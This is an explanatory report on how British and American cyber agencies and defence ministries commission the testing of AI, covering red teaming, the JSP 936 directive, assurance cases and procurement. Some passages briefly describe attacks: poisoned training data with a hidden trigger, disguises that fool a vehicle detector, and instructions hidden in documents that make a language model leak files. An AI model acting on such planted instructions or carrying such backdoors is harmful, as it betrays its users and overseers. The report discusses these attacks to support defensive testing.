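# How national cyber agencies and defence ministries commission the testing of AI

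## What AI assurance is and which public bodies pay for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) assurance is the work of measuring, judging and communicating how far an AI system does what it should, lawfully and safely. Suppose a supplier offers a defence ministry a model that spots vehicles in drone video, and says it finds 95 in every 100. Officials must decide whether to trust the model, and for which missions. They can take the supplier's word, run their own trials, or pay an outside firm, university or institute to test the model.

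Public bodies in Britain and the United States now pay for outside tests of this kind, and for research into how AI systems fail and how attackers exploit them. The buyers include cyber agencies, defence ministries and newer institutes that examine the most capable models. Britain has the most complete public record.

### Three questions about a system

People in the field use the word "assurance" loosely. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, drew on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia. Some of them thought mainly of security and performance, others of legal compliance and ethical checks, and one official said that Americans tend to say "risk management" instead. Powell and Oswald's own definition has three parts: whether the system does everything its supplier says it will do and nothing it shouldn't; whether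 it fits established ethical principles and the values of the organisation that will use it; and whether it is lawful and suitable in the particular use. Their executive summary gives a shorter version without the legal test, but Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) adopted the full one in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*.

The drone model could pass on one question and fail on another. It might find vehicles as well as the supplier promises but also send unrequested footage to the supplier's servers. It might work perfectly and be lawful for monitoring a flooded valley, but unlawful for following one person's car. Each answer therefore applies only to a system in a particular use, and a ministry that moves the model from disaster relief to targeting has to ask the questions again.

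The definition of assurance also includes communication. A 95% detection rate is of little use to a commander who doesn't know the conditions it was measured in, such as the light, the haze and the drone's height. Somebody has to explain those limits in terms a non-specialist can act on.

Powell and Oswald's interviewees broadly agreed that assurance does not remove risk, set rigid rules for developers or rank systems against one another by score. They also worried that it could give false comfort. A review can become a rubber stamp if the reviewers lack skill or diligence, and some national security officials avoid the word "assurance" because it may suggest that no risk remains.

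### Who tests, and by what methods

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists three parties that can carry out assurance: the developer, the organisation deploying the system and an outside provider. The developer knows the design and the training data and can examine every part of the model, but it also wants to sell the product. Developers commonly describe their work in a model card, a standard record of a model's purpose, training data, test results and limits, but Powell and Oswald observe that suppliers tend to use it to promote the product. The buyer knows the mission and may hold secret footage that suppliers are not allowed to see, but it may lack the engineers, or the contractual right, to look inside the model. A third-party provider neither built the system nor will use it, so it has less reason to favour the product, but it can examine only what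 the developer and the buyer let it see.

Powell and Oswald also write of third-party AI, by which they mean any system for which at least one stage of design, development or deployment happens partly or wholly outside the organisation that will use it. An army that uses its own staff to test a bought-in model is therefore doing in-house assurance of third-party AI.

Responsibility for testing can also pass from one organisation to another. British police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to run independent tests of accuracy and bias for live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Karner and colleagues report that the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

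An evaluation is a planned test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. For the vehicle detector, testers would collect video that the developer never saw, have people mark every vehicle in it, run the model, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave, either by hand or with programs. A red team might drape netting over a lorry, or print a pattern that leads the detector to classify it as a shed, and keep adjusting the disguise until the detector gets it wrong.

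The two methods produce different evidence. An evaluation estimates how often the model fails in expected conditions. A successful red team proves that a particular failure exists and gives some idea of how much effort an attacker would need to find it, but one that finds nothing may have run out of time. Red teaming is also far less familiar to industry. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by DSIT, then Britain's science and technology ministry, drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders and put familiarity with performance testing at 94% and with red teaming at 35%.

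Many services on sale use neither method. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, describes governance, empirical and technical assessments. Roughly, a governance assessor reads an organisation's policies and records, an empirical assessor measures the system's outputs, and a technical assessor inspects the data, code and model. A buyer that pays for "assurance" without specifying the type may get a review of paperwork when it wanted the system tested.

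Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a published standard. In Britain, UKAS, the national accreditation service, accredits certifiers by checking that they are competent and impartial. Unlike an evaluation report, which describes how one system performed, a certificate covers only what is in its standard. In late 2024 DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK.

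### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A ministry that buys a payroll program can specify what it should do, and engineers can check the code against that specification. If the program miscalculates overtime, they can find the faulty line and correct it. Handwritten programs still go out with undetected bugs, but AI models are much harder to check because nobody writes their rules by hand. To build a vehicle detector, for example, developers feed labelled images to a network, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. Engineers cannot simply read those numbers to find out how the model recognises a lorry. If it fails on lorries under snow, they can add snowy pictures and train it again, but retraining may change how it handles images it got right before, so they must also repeat the old tests.

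A typical detector scores how likely each object is to be a vehicle, and somebody chooses the score above which the screen shows it as a vehicle. A lower threshold means fewer missed vehicles but more false alarms. A supplier's single accuracy figure therefore depends on a threshold that the buyer might have set differently. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

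Testers have to work from samples, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of a model's reliability. Suppose the ministry tries the model on 100 vehicles and it finds 95. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%. Rare, serious errors are even harder to rule out. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at the same level of confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be one in 100, and testers would need about 30,000 such trials to lower that limit to one in 10,000. These calculations assume that the test images resemble those the model will process in service, and that no adversary chose them to fool it, but an army at war cannot rely on either assumption.

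The model's supply chain is opaque too. The supplier may have bought its images from one company and started from a model that another company published. One official told Powell and Oswald that the origin of the data was the "biggest issue" with third-party AI, and another listed poisoned data among the risks. Poisoning means that somebody has planted doctored examples in the training data, perhaps so that the model ignores any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss that, since none of the test vehicles would carry the mark. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) argues that managing the risks of opaque and unreliable AI, such as damaged assets, disrupted services and lawsuits, benefits developers as well as the companies that deploy their systems.

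A model that tests well can also lose accuracy after delivery as the data it receives changes, which is called drift. The model itself does not change, but winter comes, the air force fits a new camera, or the enemy starts moving supplies in civilian pickups. A conventional program often stops with an error message when it receives unfamiliar input, but a drifting model keeps producing scores that look much like the old ones, so nobody notices the decline unless somebody keeps checking a sample of its output against known answers. This is why Powell and Oswald's definition of assurance says that it repeats throughout a system's life. This is difficult in practice because the checking continues, and costs money, long after the ministry has accepted delivery.

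### The public buyers and what each wants

Public bodies commission three kinds of work: tests of systems they may buy, tests of frontier models for risks to national security, and research into attacks on AI and defences against them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Defence ministries are the main customers for pre-purchase testing. In Britain's Ministry of Defence, the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) leads on adopting and assuring AI, under the departmental directive JSP 936. It wants to know whether a product works well enough for a particular military job, and under what restrictions. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research body, supplies the science behind these judgements and published a guide to assuring AI and autonomous systems in 2021. In the United States, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence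 Office (CDAO) promotes the use of data and AI across the Department of Defense, and needs test methods and results that the armed services can apply to their own purchases.

Governments commission frontier testing to learn what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a model, and whether people can keep it under control, whether or not they plan to buy it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after their release, checking among other things how useful they are in cyberattacks and how strong their safeguards are. By its own account, AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and is putting over £15 million into research grants. It belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when the government announced that it would share out that department's functions. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AISI to the Cabinet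 Office, at the centre of government.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives ministers comparisons such as how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills. Anyone can download an open-weight model's learned numbers, so no company can withdraw the model or watch how people use it. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before a new attack skill becomes available to everyone, but the comparison doesn't show whether a ministry should install either model. The UK government describes AISI's scope as the security risks of advanced AI, as distinct from assurance across the whole chain of developers and users.

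AISI tests companies' models as a third party and funds outside researchers. Its role is growing, and according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister has offered AI companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. The announcement also reports another £500 million in the Budget for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for testing.

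The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI works with American developers to test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it also examines foreign models. Because it is part of the Commerce Department, it has an interest in standards that industry can adopt as well as in security findings.

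Research into attacks and defences matters most to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC advises government, companies and the public, and helps to manage serious incidents. It has to understand how attackers target AI and how they use it. An attacker may hide instructions in a document so that a language model leaks a user's files when it reads them, or may change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to see. The NCSC needs to know which attacks work outside the laboratory and which defences stop them, so that it can write guidance. A verdict on one product would be of limited use to it. Dstl commissions similar research for military systems, which another state's army may attack.

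The same red-teaming skills are useful to all of these customers, and one university group might work for several of them, but how a finding can be used depends on why the work was commissioned. A purchase test helps a buyer decide about one system in one setting, and its results carry over poorly to other systems or settings. Research on a class of attacks applies widely but doesn't establish whether a particular product resists them.

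### How big the market is

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate how much assurance British suppliers provide. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* puts their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion. DSIT describes this as the gross value added of 524 firms with about 12,572 employees, and the government treats it as the value for 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services used up in production, so the figure is smaller than the firms' total sales.

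Only 84 of the 524 companies specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the total. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 are what DSIT calls in-house adopters. What they sell ranges from training and strategic advice to technical tools for assessing AI systems. The 524 include developers that sell customers tools for checking the developers' own models, which is not third-party assurance. The UK government cited both "over 524 companies" and "161 UK-based assurance firms" in the same 2025 document, without explaining the difference.

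The estimate is an imperfect guide to government contracts because it includes much work unrelated to defence or security. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as key customers of the specialist firms. The estimate also excludes universities, non-profit bodies and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services, although cyber agencies and defence laboratories turn to such organisations for research.

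## The standards that the evidence must meet

A ministry has to decide what a test of a vehicle detector must show before it pays anyone to run it. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets out most of these requirements in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). JSP 936 directs the ministry's own staff and applies from early research to disposal. It exempts search engines, predictive text on phones and common office tools whose output carries little risk, but lists object detection for surveillance as an example of a system it covers.

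In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks recommended practice. Some things an outside tester would want are only recommended, including evidence that the testing was sufficient. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Because compliance depends on how a system does its job, the MOD keeps no list of approved systems, and a firm can't look up whether the ministry accepts vehicle detectors in general.

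### Who approves what

Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood. The rating determines who has to approve the project. The MOD counts reliability among its five ethical principles, so a detector that misses too many vehicles is an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |
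| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example through the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The armed service, command or other top-level organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. A detector that directs artillery might rate as severe on its own, but as major if an analyst checks every detection. The lower rating depends on the analyst catching the errors, which also needs to be tested. A team that overestimates its safeguards may also send the decision to a less senior approver than the project needs.

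### Testing inside and outside the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the vehicle detector, it might specify one type of camera, a height of 100 to 400 metres, daylight, temperate countryside and no more than light haze. Under JSP 936, teams must define these conditions and explain them to operators and to the risk owner, the person accountable for the consequences of failure. They must also constrain the system, for example by place, time or function. The vehicle detector's software might switch itself off above 400 metres.

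Tests must cover the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. Testers therefore need footage taken from 390 metres, at dusk and through haze, as well as clear pictures taken at noon. If the ministry adapts a civilian product, such as a detector for monitoring traffic, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the developer had in mind and test for any loss of performance.

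The MOD also requires proof that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. If snow covers the ground, for example, a safe detector might warn the operator that it can't judge the picture, while an unsafe one might show an empty screen, which the operator could mistake for a confident finding of no vehicles. The directive acknowledges that identifying every such input isn't feasible, and another clause limits the duty to inputs that people can reasonably expect, which in defence may include an enemy's deliberate deceptions. Someone still has to choose which snowfalls, camera faults and disguises to test, and a shorter list will reveal fewer failures.

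Teams must keep separate data for training the model, for the developer's own tests and for verification by a separate team. The directive recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible. An outside firm can help by filming vehicles that the developer has never seen, but the verification team does not have to come from another organisation.

### Monitoring and changes after delivery

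Once a system is in service, its users must monitor its surroundings and its performance. Monitoring the detector's surroundings could take little work, because instruments already record the drone's height and the time of day. Monitoring its performance takes more, because people have to keep checking samples of the output. The MOD asks for monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and leaves each project to decide whether that means daily or yearly.

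An update also requires new evidence. After a supplier retrains a model, testers must check both its new and its old behaviour. Substantial changes to the computer that runs the model, such as a new processor or operating system, also require performance to be demonstrated again. A test report on one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and the contract has to say who pays for the retest.

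If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

### Outside help and the Responsible AI Senior Officers

MOD teams must bring in support from external organisations when they lack the competence in-house. The stated aim of this support is to supervise the ministry's staff and build their skills, so teams have no duty to commission an independent test. A team could meet the requirement by hiring a firm to coach its staff, even if the firm never examined the model. A clause on suppliers comes closer to requiring outside tests. Under that clause, teams must have the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI built in-house, and they may need extra assurance capacity if a supplier's evidence is inadequate. Neither clause requires the tester to be independent of the supplier.

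Each of the ministry's top-level organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that it has suitable processes, training and ways to escalate concerns. These officers used to be called "AI Ethics Accountable Senior Officers", and minutes from the MOD (2024) record the formal launch of their community under the new title. Every year the organisations' boards must give the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

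The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officers' first-year report, lists 17 organisations with an officer in post, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. Several had updated their internal policies in response to JSP 936, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Most had a good understanding of where they were using AI.

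The most significant problem across all the officers' statements was a lack of suitably qualified and experienced staff. The officers also wanted more consistent contract terms, and larger organisations needed dedicated support teams. The work of turning the general policy into guidance for particular uses was unfinished. Some organisations lacked the maturity to judge what suppliers were offering.

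The report is based on the organisations' own statements and does not give the number of systems at each risk level or the number that passed their tests. It is therefore better evidence for the gaps officials admitted than for the quality of governance they praised. The closing summary includes a promise to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them.

A firm's report on the vehicle detector should go to the risk owner, who decides whether the evidence is good enough. The officers do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring individual ones.

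### The documents a project has to complete

DAIC's AI Assurance Framework turns the directive into paperwork that a project team can complete. Di Cooke's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes three parts: a model card template, a risk assessment process that follows the five-level rating, and guidance on the questions to ask.

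In the detector's risk assessment, the team would consider whom a missed vehicle or a false alarm might harm, how likely that is and which controls reduce the danger. The question guidance gives the team questions for each stage of the system's life, such as where the images came from or who will notice if performance falls. For ethics, *The UK's AI Principles*, a page in a set of online resources on military ethics, outlines a five-question primer, an assessment of the people affected and a question sheet for each of the MOD's principles.

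DAIC added an AI Practitioner's Handbook in 2026. Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the handbook sets out recommended activities, evidence requirements and routes for escalating problems for suppliers. It also includes system cards, because a model card covers too little of the setting in which the model works. A system card for the detector would also cover the drone, the radio link, the operator's screen and the analyst. The handbook's part on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

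Some defence organisations adapt DAIC's framework to their own work. This can make the framework's questions more relevant, but a firm that tests similar models for the Army and the Navy may have to present the same evidence in two ways.

The British intelligence agency GCHQ developed Bailo, a system for storing models with their model cards, and released its code for anyone to use. Bailo separates technical review from policy review, so one reviewer can judge whether a model's test results are sound while another decides whether its proposed use is acceptable.

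The 2024 framework by Powell and Oswald extends this approach to suppliers' AI in national security. CETaS (2024), the Alan Turing Institute centre that published it, says agencies need such a framework because they lack the skills and money to build everything themselves, but lose direct oversight when they buy from outside. The supplier and the agency together complete a system card covering law, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics, and companion guidance explains what counts as good evidence. The framework's main weaknesses are that it takes a lot of expertise to use and depends on suppliers' willingness to share information. If the detector's developer won't disclose where its images came from, the supply chain section will have a gap that the agency may be unable to fill.

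### From evidence to an assurance case

An assurance case connects the evidence in a file of completed cards to the conclusion that a system is fit for use, which the cards alone don't show. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. Claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what people have observed about the system. An argument is the reason observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in service.

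The NCSC uses this structure in principles-based assurance, its approach to judging the security of technology products. An assessor starts with broad security principles, breaks them down into claims about the product and looks for evidence and arguments to support each claim, rather than working through a fixed checklist. Two manufacturers can therefore satisfy the same principle with different designs. The approach was not designed specifically for AI, and accredited cyber test laboratories apply it to other kinds of product.

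A similar proposal for the US Department of Defense, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), uses claims to organise evidence, from records of training data to cyber security test reports. It divides the work into three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it.

A small case for the vehicle detector shows how the parts fit together. The numbers are invented.

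- **Claim:** Within its operational design domain, at the threshold set for delivery, the detector finds at least 90% of vehicles.
- **Evidence:** An outside firm films 600 vehicles that the supplier has never seen, and trained staff mark each one. The detector finds 564 of them, or 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 96%. The firm's records confirm that it used the same model version, camera and threshold that the ministry will receive.
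- **Argument:** The footage is representative of what the detector will see on missions, and the staff marked the vehicles correctly. The measured rate is therefore a fair estimate of the rate in service, and the whole interval lies above 90%.

The case could fail if the footage is not representative of real missions. Suppose 560 of the vehicles appeared in clear air at low or medium height, and the detector found 534 of them, or 95%. The other 40 appeared in haze near the 400-metre limit, and the detector found only 30, or 75%. If half the vehicles on real missions appear in the harder conditions, the expected detection rate is the average of the two figures, about 85%, and the claim is false even though every number in the evidence is correct.

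The firm could have exposed the problem by reporting results for the hazy footage separately, which is one reason to test at the boundaries of the domain. The ministry could then ask for a better model, or narrow the domain to clear air and accept a less useful detector. The interval would also understate the uncertainty if the 600 vehicles came from a handful of convoys, because they would resemble one another.

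Richard, Cooke and colleagues consider the argument the weak point for AI agents in military command. Agents choose their own steps, use software tools and may remember earlier work, so an agent can differ from the version that testers examined even if nobody has updated it. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that agents undermine, such as that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. They conclude that the documented methods can't support broad claims about a whole system, but that narrower claims about a bounded mission remain possible as methods mature. Their study excludes classical machine learning, which would include a simple vehicle detector, but the case for the detector also depends on how closely the test matches the mission.

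Assurance cases are also hard to audit. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with industry and other stakeholders in a project on certifying AI, notes that an auditor must be an expert in both safety and data science. A supplier might also want to hide part of its case to protect trade secrets. The ministry would then see, for example, a claim about the training data without the evidence behind it.

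### How much evidence is enough

JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it, and risk owners must judge whether the evidence supports that confidence. It expressly provides no scale of dependability. No minimum levels of assurance are public for the five risk ratings, and Cooke recommends that DAIC publish them so that testers and suppliers know what they have to meet.

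The ministry may have more precise rules that outsiders can't see. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl, says the public cannot access the ethical risk toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936, although this may change. Access is not the only difficulty. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-written news summary, Cockburn and Farrow's 2026 review of the directive identified eight areas where it is hard to apply, and the review's abstract lists the adequacy of evidence and argument first.

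The gap affects the price firms bid as well as the verdict. Suppose the ministry asks for a test of a detector with a "major" rating, and one firm offers to film 600 vehicles while another offers 6,000. If both measured a detection rate of 94%, the smaller test would give an interval of about 92% to 96% and the larger one about 93.4% to 94.6%. Either firm could describe its plan as proportionate to the risk. The ministry might choose the cheaper bid before it has decided how much precision it needs.

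The winner also cannot certify that the detector "meets JSP 936 at major". It can report what it measured, under which conditions and with how much uncertainty, but the risk owner has to decide whether that is enough. If the risk owner sets the pass mark only after seeing the results, a deadline or a shortage of alternatives could lead them to set it lower. A careful firm would therefore get the claim, the required detection rate and the level of confidence in writing before it starts filming.

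There are good reasons not to set one numerical standard for every system at a given risk level. A vehicle detector and a language model that advises on promotions could have the same risk rating but need different numbers of test cases. The right standard may also depend on what the system replaces. If analysts find 80% of the vehicles in a video and a detector finds 85%, the detector could be an improvement even though it would fail a general requirement of 90%. JSP 936 allows comparisons with existing methods. A commander in a fast-moving war might also reasonably accept uncertainty that would be unacceptable in a peacetime purchase. A fixed pass mark would also tempt suppliers to choose easy footage for their tests.

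Relying on judgement alone has drawbacks, though. Different auditors would ideally reach the same result, but participants in the 2022 certification discussions identified objective criteria for accepting an assurance case as an unsolved problem. Two risk owners in the MOD could read the same report on the detector and make opposite decisions without either breaking the rules. Good judgement also requires people who understand the evidence, and the ministry's officers named the shortage of such people as their biggest problem.

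DAIC could set minimum requirements for the kind of evidence and leave the pass mark to the risk owner. For a detector rated major or above, it might require footage that the supplier has never held, separate results for each boundary of the domain and a stated confidence interval. Before the test, the risk owner would have to choose the detection rate that the mission needs. Firms could then price the same basic job, and the ministry could accept an imperfect system when the alternative was worse.

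## In-house or outside: how British bodies decide and award contracts

Once an army team has decided what a test of its vehicle detector must show, it has to choose who will run the test. The best evidence on how British bodies make that choice is a January 2026 study by Karner and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London. Between August and October 2025, they reviewed government guidance and public information on the assurance market, and held 15 interviews with government representatives and suppliers in defence, national security and policing.

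### Who keeps the work in-house

The intelligence agencies do most of their AI testing themselves. They adopted AI early, when few companies sold assurance, and they already employed people who could build the testing processes. One organisation in the intelligence community reviews its models, checks their origins and runs audits internally, and uses outside tools only for some specialist tests.

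Interviewees credited defence with "pockets of excellence" in testing safety and performance, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". The armed forces have long experience of testing dangerous equipment but too few AI specialists and too little secure computing, so several interviewees called outside testers "critical". DAIC, the ministry's AI centre, is still working out the balance with the front line commands. It also faces a cultural problem, because some colleagues see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" while others get on with delivery.

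Many police organisations are at an early stage. They can't describe sensitive operations to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same few vetted companies. Interviewees worried that forces would come to depend on those companies for assurance as well as for the AI itself.

One government interviewee described an ambition to divide the work. For the vehicle detector, the ministry would set the required detection rate and the conditions. Industry would build the detector and produce evidence that it achieved that rate under those conditions. The ministry would validate the result, using its own staff or another outside tester. Somebody in government would first have to write the thresholds, and JSP 936 provides none. The ministry would also still need people who can judge whether industry's evidence is sound.

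Karner and colleagues compare five approaches, some of them already in use:

| Approach | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | Staff gain expertise and can fit the process to their own organisation | Expensive to set up, and knowledge may stay in one place |
| Outside testing | Available at once, and competition may produce better methods | No certification to identify good testers, and government staff don't gain the skills |
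| Mixed | Keeps many benefits of outside testing and avoids overspending on low-risk systems | Staff may not trust the outside testers |
| Public laboratories that several bodies share | Specialist staff are ready to start quickly | Queues, and a risk of testing models alone and missing faults that appear when they join a larger system |
| Competitions between suppliers' models | A quick way to find the strongest models | Hard to use for AI built into a vehicle or weapon |

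### Why bodies go outside, and what stops them

Government bodies hire outside testers partly because they lack the skills, time and money to do the testing themselves. Outside firms may also have specialised tools that a government team would struggle to build, such as software that scans models for vulnerabilities. Some officials also wanted independent testing because they saw a supplier's safety claims about its own product as self-assessment. They thought tools built inside government could benefit from outside review too.

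The cost argument for outsourcing is weaker. Karner and colleagues report that "some interviewees" considered outsourcing cheaper than building test facilities, at least in the short term, but they cite only one interview and give no prices. An industry interviewee argued that firms would bear the cost of hiring and training testers, but firms would presumably recover it in their fees.

Secrecy is one of the hardest barriers to overcome. A firm can't design a realistic test for the detector without knowing where the drones will fly and what they will look for, which the ministry may be unable to disclose. The work may have to go to a List X contractor, a company approved to hold classified material on its own premises, or to people who already have security clearance. Vetting a new company takes time. One interviewee described existing internal processes as "free resources", although using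 them presumably takes staff away from other work.

Good firms also have trouble proving their quality. Officials struggle to compare offers without certification, and often adapt an in-house process instead. A certification body might not solve the problem quickly, because its assessors may know too little about defence. Some providers focus on frontier models, but defence and security bodies need to assure a much wider range of systems, including ordinary ones such as vehicle detectors.

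Short contracts discourage firms from investing. A start-up may not survive a gap between a pilot and a larger order, or may refuse a job that would require it to give up the rights to a tool it had built. Much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence won't arrive until 2027. Some buyers don't look for assurance because they assume every system the government buys has already had it. Others distrust outside work in principle, and one interviewee would not accept a process that took place entirely "outside of Crown control".

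The shortage of skills is a reason to contract out testing, but it also makes contracting out harder to do well. A team without the engineers to test a detector probably also lacks people who can tell a good testing bid from a poor one.

Fifteen interviews can show that a reason or a barrier exists, but not how common it is. The researchers chose interviewees for their relevance, some of whom sell assurance. Industry participants are the source of the claims that outside testing is available immediately and that it moves hiring costs to industry. Several conclusions depend on very few people. The researchers cite a government interview of 7 October 2025 for the intelligence organisation's in-house practice, for the opinion that national security bodies generally do assurance well, and for the mixed model. Other interviews support the general finding that the agencies test in-house, but the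 mixed model appears to be one person's hope and not yet a policy.

Contract notices are a useful check on what officials said they wanted, because they show what public bodies bought. Some also show how much competition there was.

### Direct awards

A direct award is a contract that a public body gives to one supplier without competition. The Procurement Act 2023 and the 2015 procurement regulations it replaced both allow this when, for technical reasons, no other supplier could do the job.

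In early 2024 DSIT, the science and technology ministry, awarded a red-teaming contract to Turing Innovations, a subsidiary of the Alan Turing Institute. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* lists the contract's value as £160,750.23 and describes the work only in its title. Officials wrote that only Turing Innovations could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", but did not give the reasons.

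The price had gone up by exactly 50%. In an earlier notice, DSIT (2024) listed two values, £107,166.82 and £160,750.23, and noted that it had amended the "time and value" on 9 April. It didn't label either figure as the original, but the higher one is almost certainly the new value, because DSIT published the other notice after a change to the contract took it over the threshold for Find a Tender, the government website for larger contracts. DSIT did not explain what the extra £53,583.41 bought. It had also originally named the wrong supplier, which it corrected in April.

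DSIT had used the same justification, almost word for word, a few months earlier. Its *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) covers a £406,100 award to the security company Trail of Bits to develop evaluations of AI cyber capabilities for the government taskforce that later became AISI. Officials referred to the company's "unique capability" without saying what it was.

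In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation, £63,542.92 to review AISI's own methods of risk assessment. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) again cited an absence of competition for technical reasons. It is plausible that very few firms could test frontier models' cyber skills in 2023, but it is harder to see why only one organisation could review a risk assessment method in 2025, when universities and consultancies do similar work. DSIT may have had a good reason, but it didn't publish one.

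DSIT made a much larger direct award for the science of testing, giving the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million, excluding tax, to run a new centre from April 2026 to March 2030 (*Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The centre will develop tools for testing AI, study good evaluation practice and help companies to check new assurance products. The case for a single supplier is easier to understand here, since the laboratory is the national measurement institute.

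This award was also more open than the earlier ones. DSIT announced its intention to award the contract on 7 January 2026, 12 days before the earliest date it could sign, so other suppliers had some warning. It recorded that it had assessed conflicts of interest, and it published performance targets. The laboratory must produce at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. These targets count activity but do not measure the quality of the research.

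Departments may keep an existing supplier for the sake of continuity. In June 2026 DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue providing security and programme support within AISI, because the work needed "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026). A department can reasonably avoid changing suppliers in the middle of a project, but a direct award leaves it with no rival bids against which to judge the price or the method.

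### Orders from a purchasing system

A dynamic purchasing system is an electronic list of approved suppliers that new firms can join at any time. When a public body has a job, it invites suitable firms on the list to bid. It doesn't have to recheck bidders' basic credentials for each job, and small firms can enter the market without waiting years for a list to reopen.

AISI chose its research and evaluations partner for cyber and autonomous capabilities through a competition among suppliers on the government's AI list. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) shows that Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won the contract in July 2025. DSIT received 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized enterprises. Readers could miss that there was a competition, because the official form puts the award in the category "without prior publication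 of a call for competition".

DSIT gave 70% of the marks for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value (wider benefits such as training or local jobs). If it used a common formula for scoring price, the cheapest bid would get all 20 points and a bid at twice the price would get 10. The more expensive bidder could make up the difference by scoring 10 more of the 70 points for quality. These weights suit evaluation research, where a cheap but badly designed test could mislead ministers.

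The initial value is £2.5 million and the total is £5 million, but DSIT did not publish what would trigger the rest of the spending. Most of the description is about AISI's mission. It includes a promise of "high quality research and evaluations" but not the number of evaluations, the types of model or the form of the results.

Defence also uses purchasing systems. The Ministry of Defence (2025) ordered £180,000 of advice from Deloitte on an "AI Passport", with the work running from August 2025 to March 2026. The passport is a set of common standards for fitting AI modules into military equipment, so that an army could, for example, move a vehicle detector from one drone to another. Dstl and DAIC wanted it for Britain and its partners in AUKUS, the security pact with Australia and the United States. Deloitte was hired to advise on standards rather than to test a model, but the standards could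 affect what later testers have to measure.

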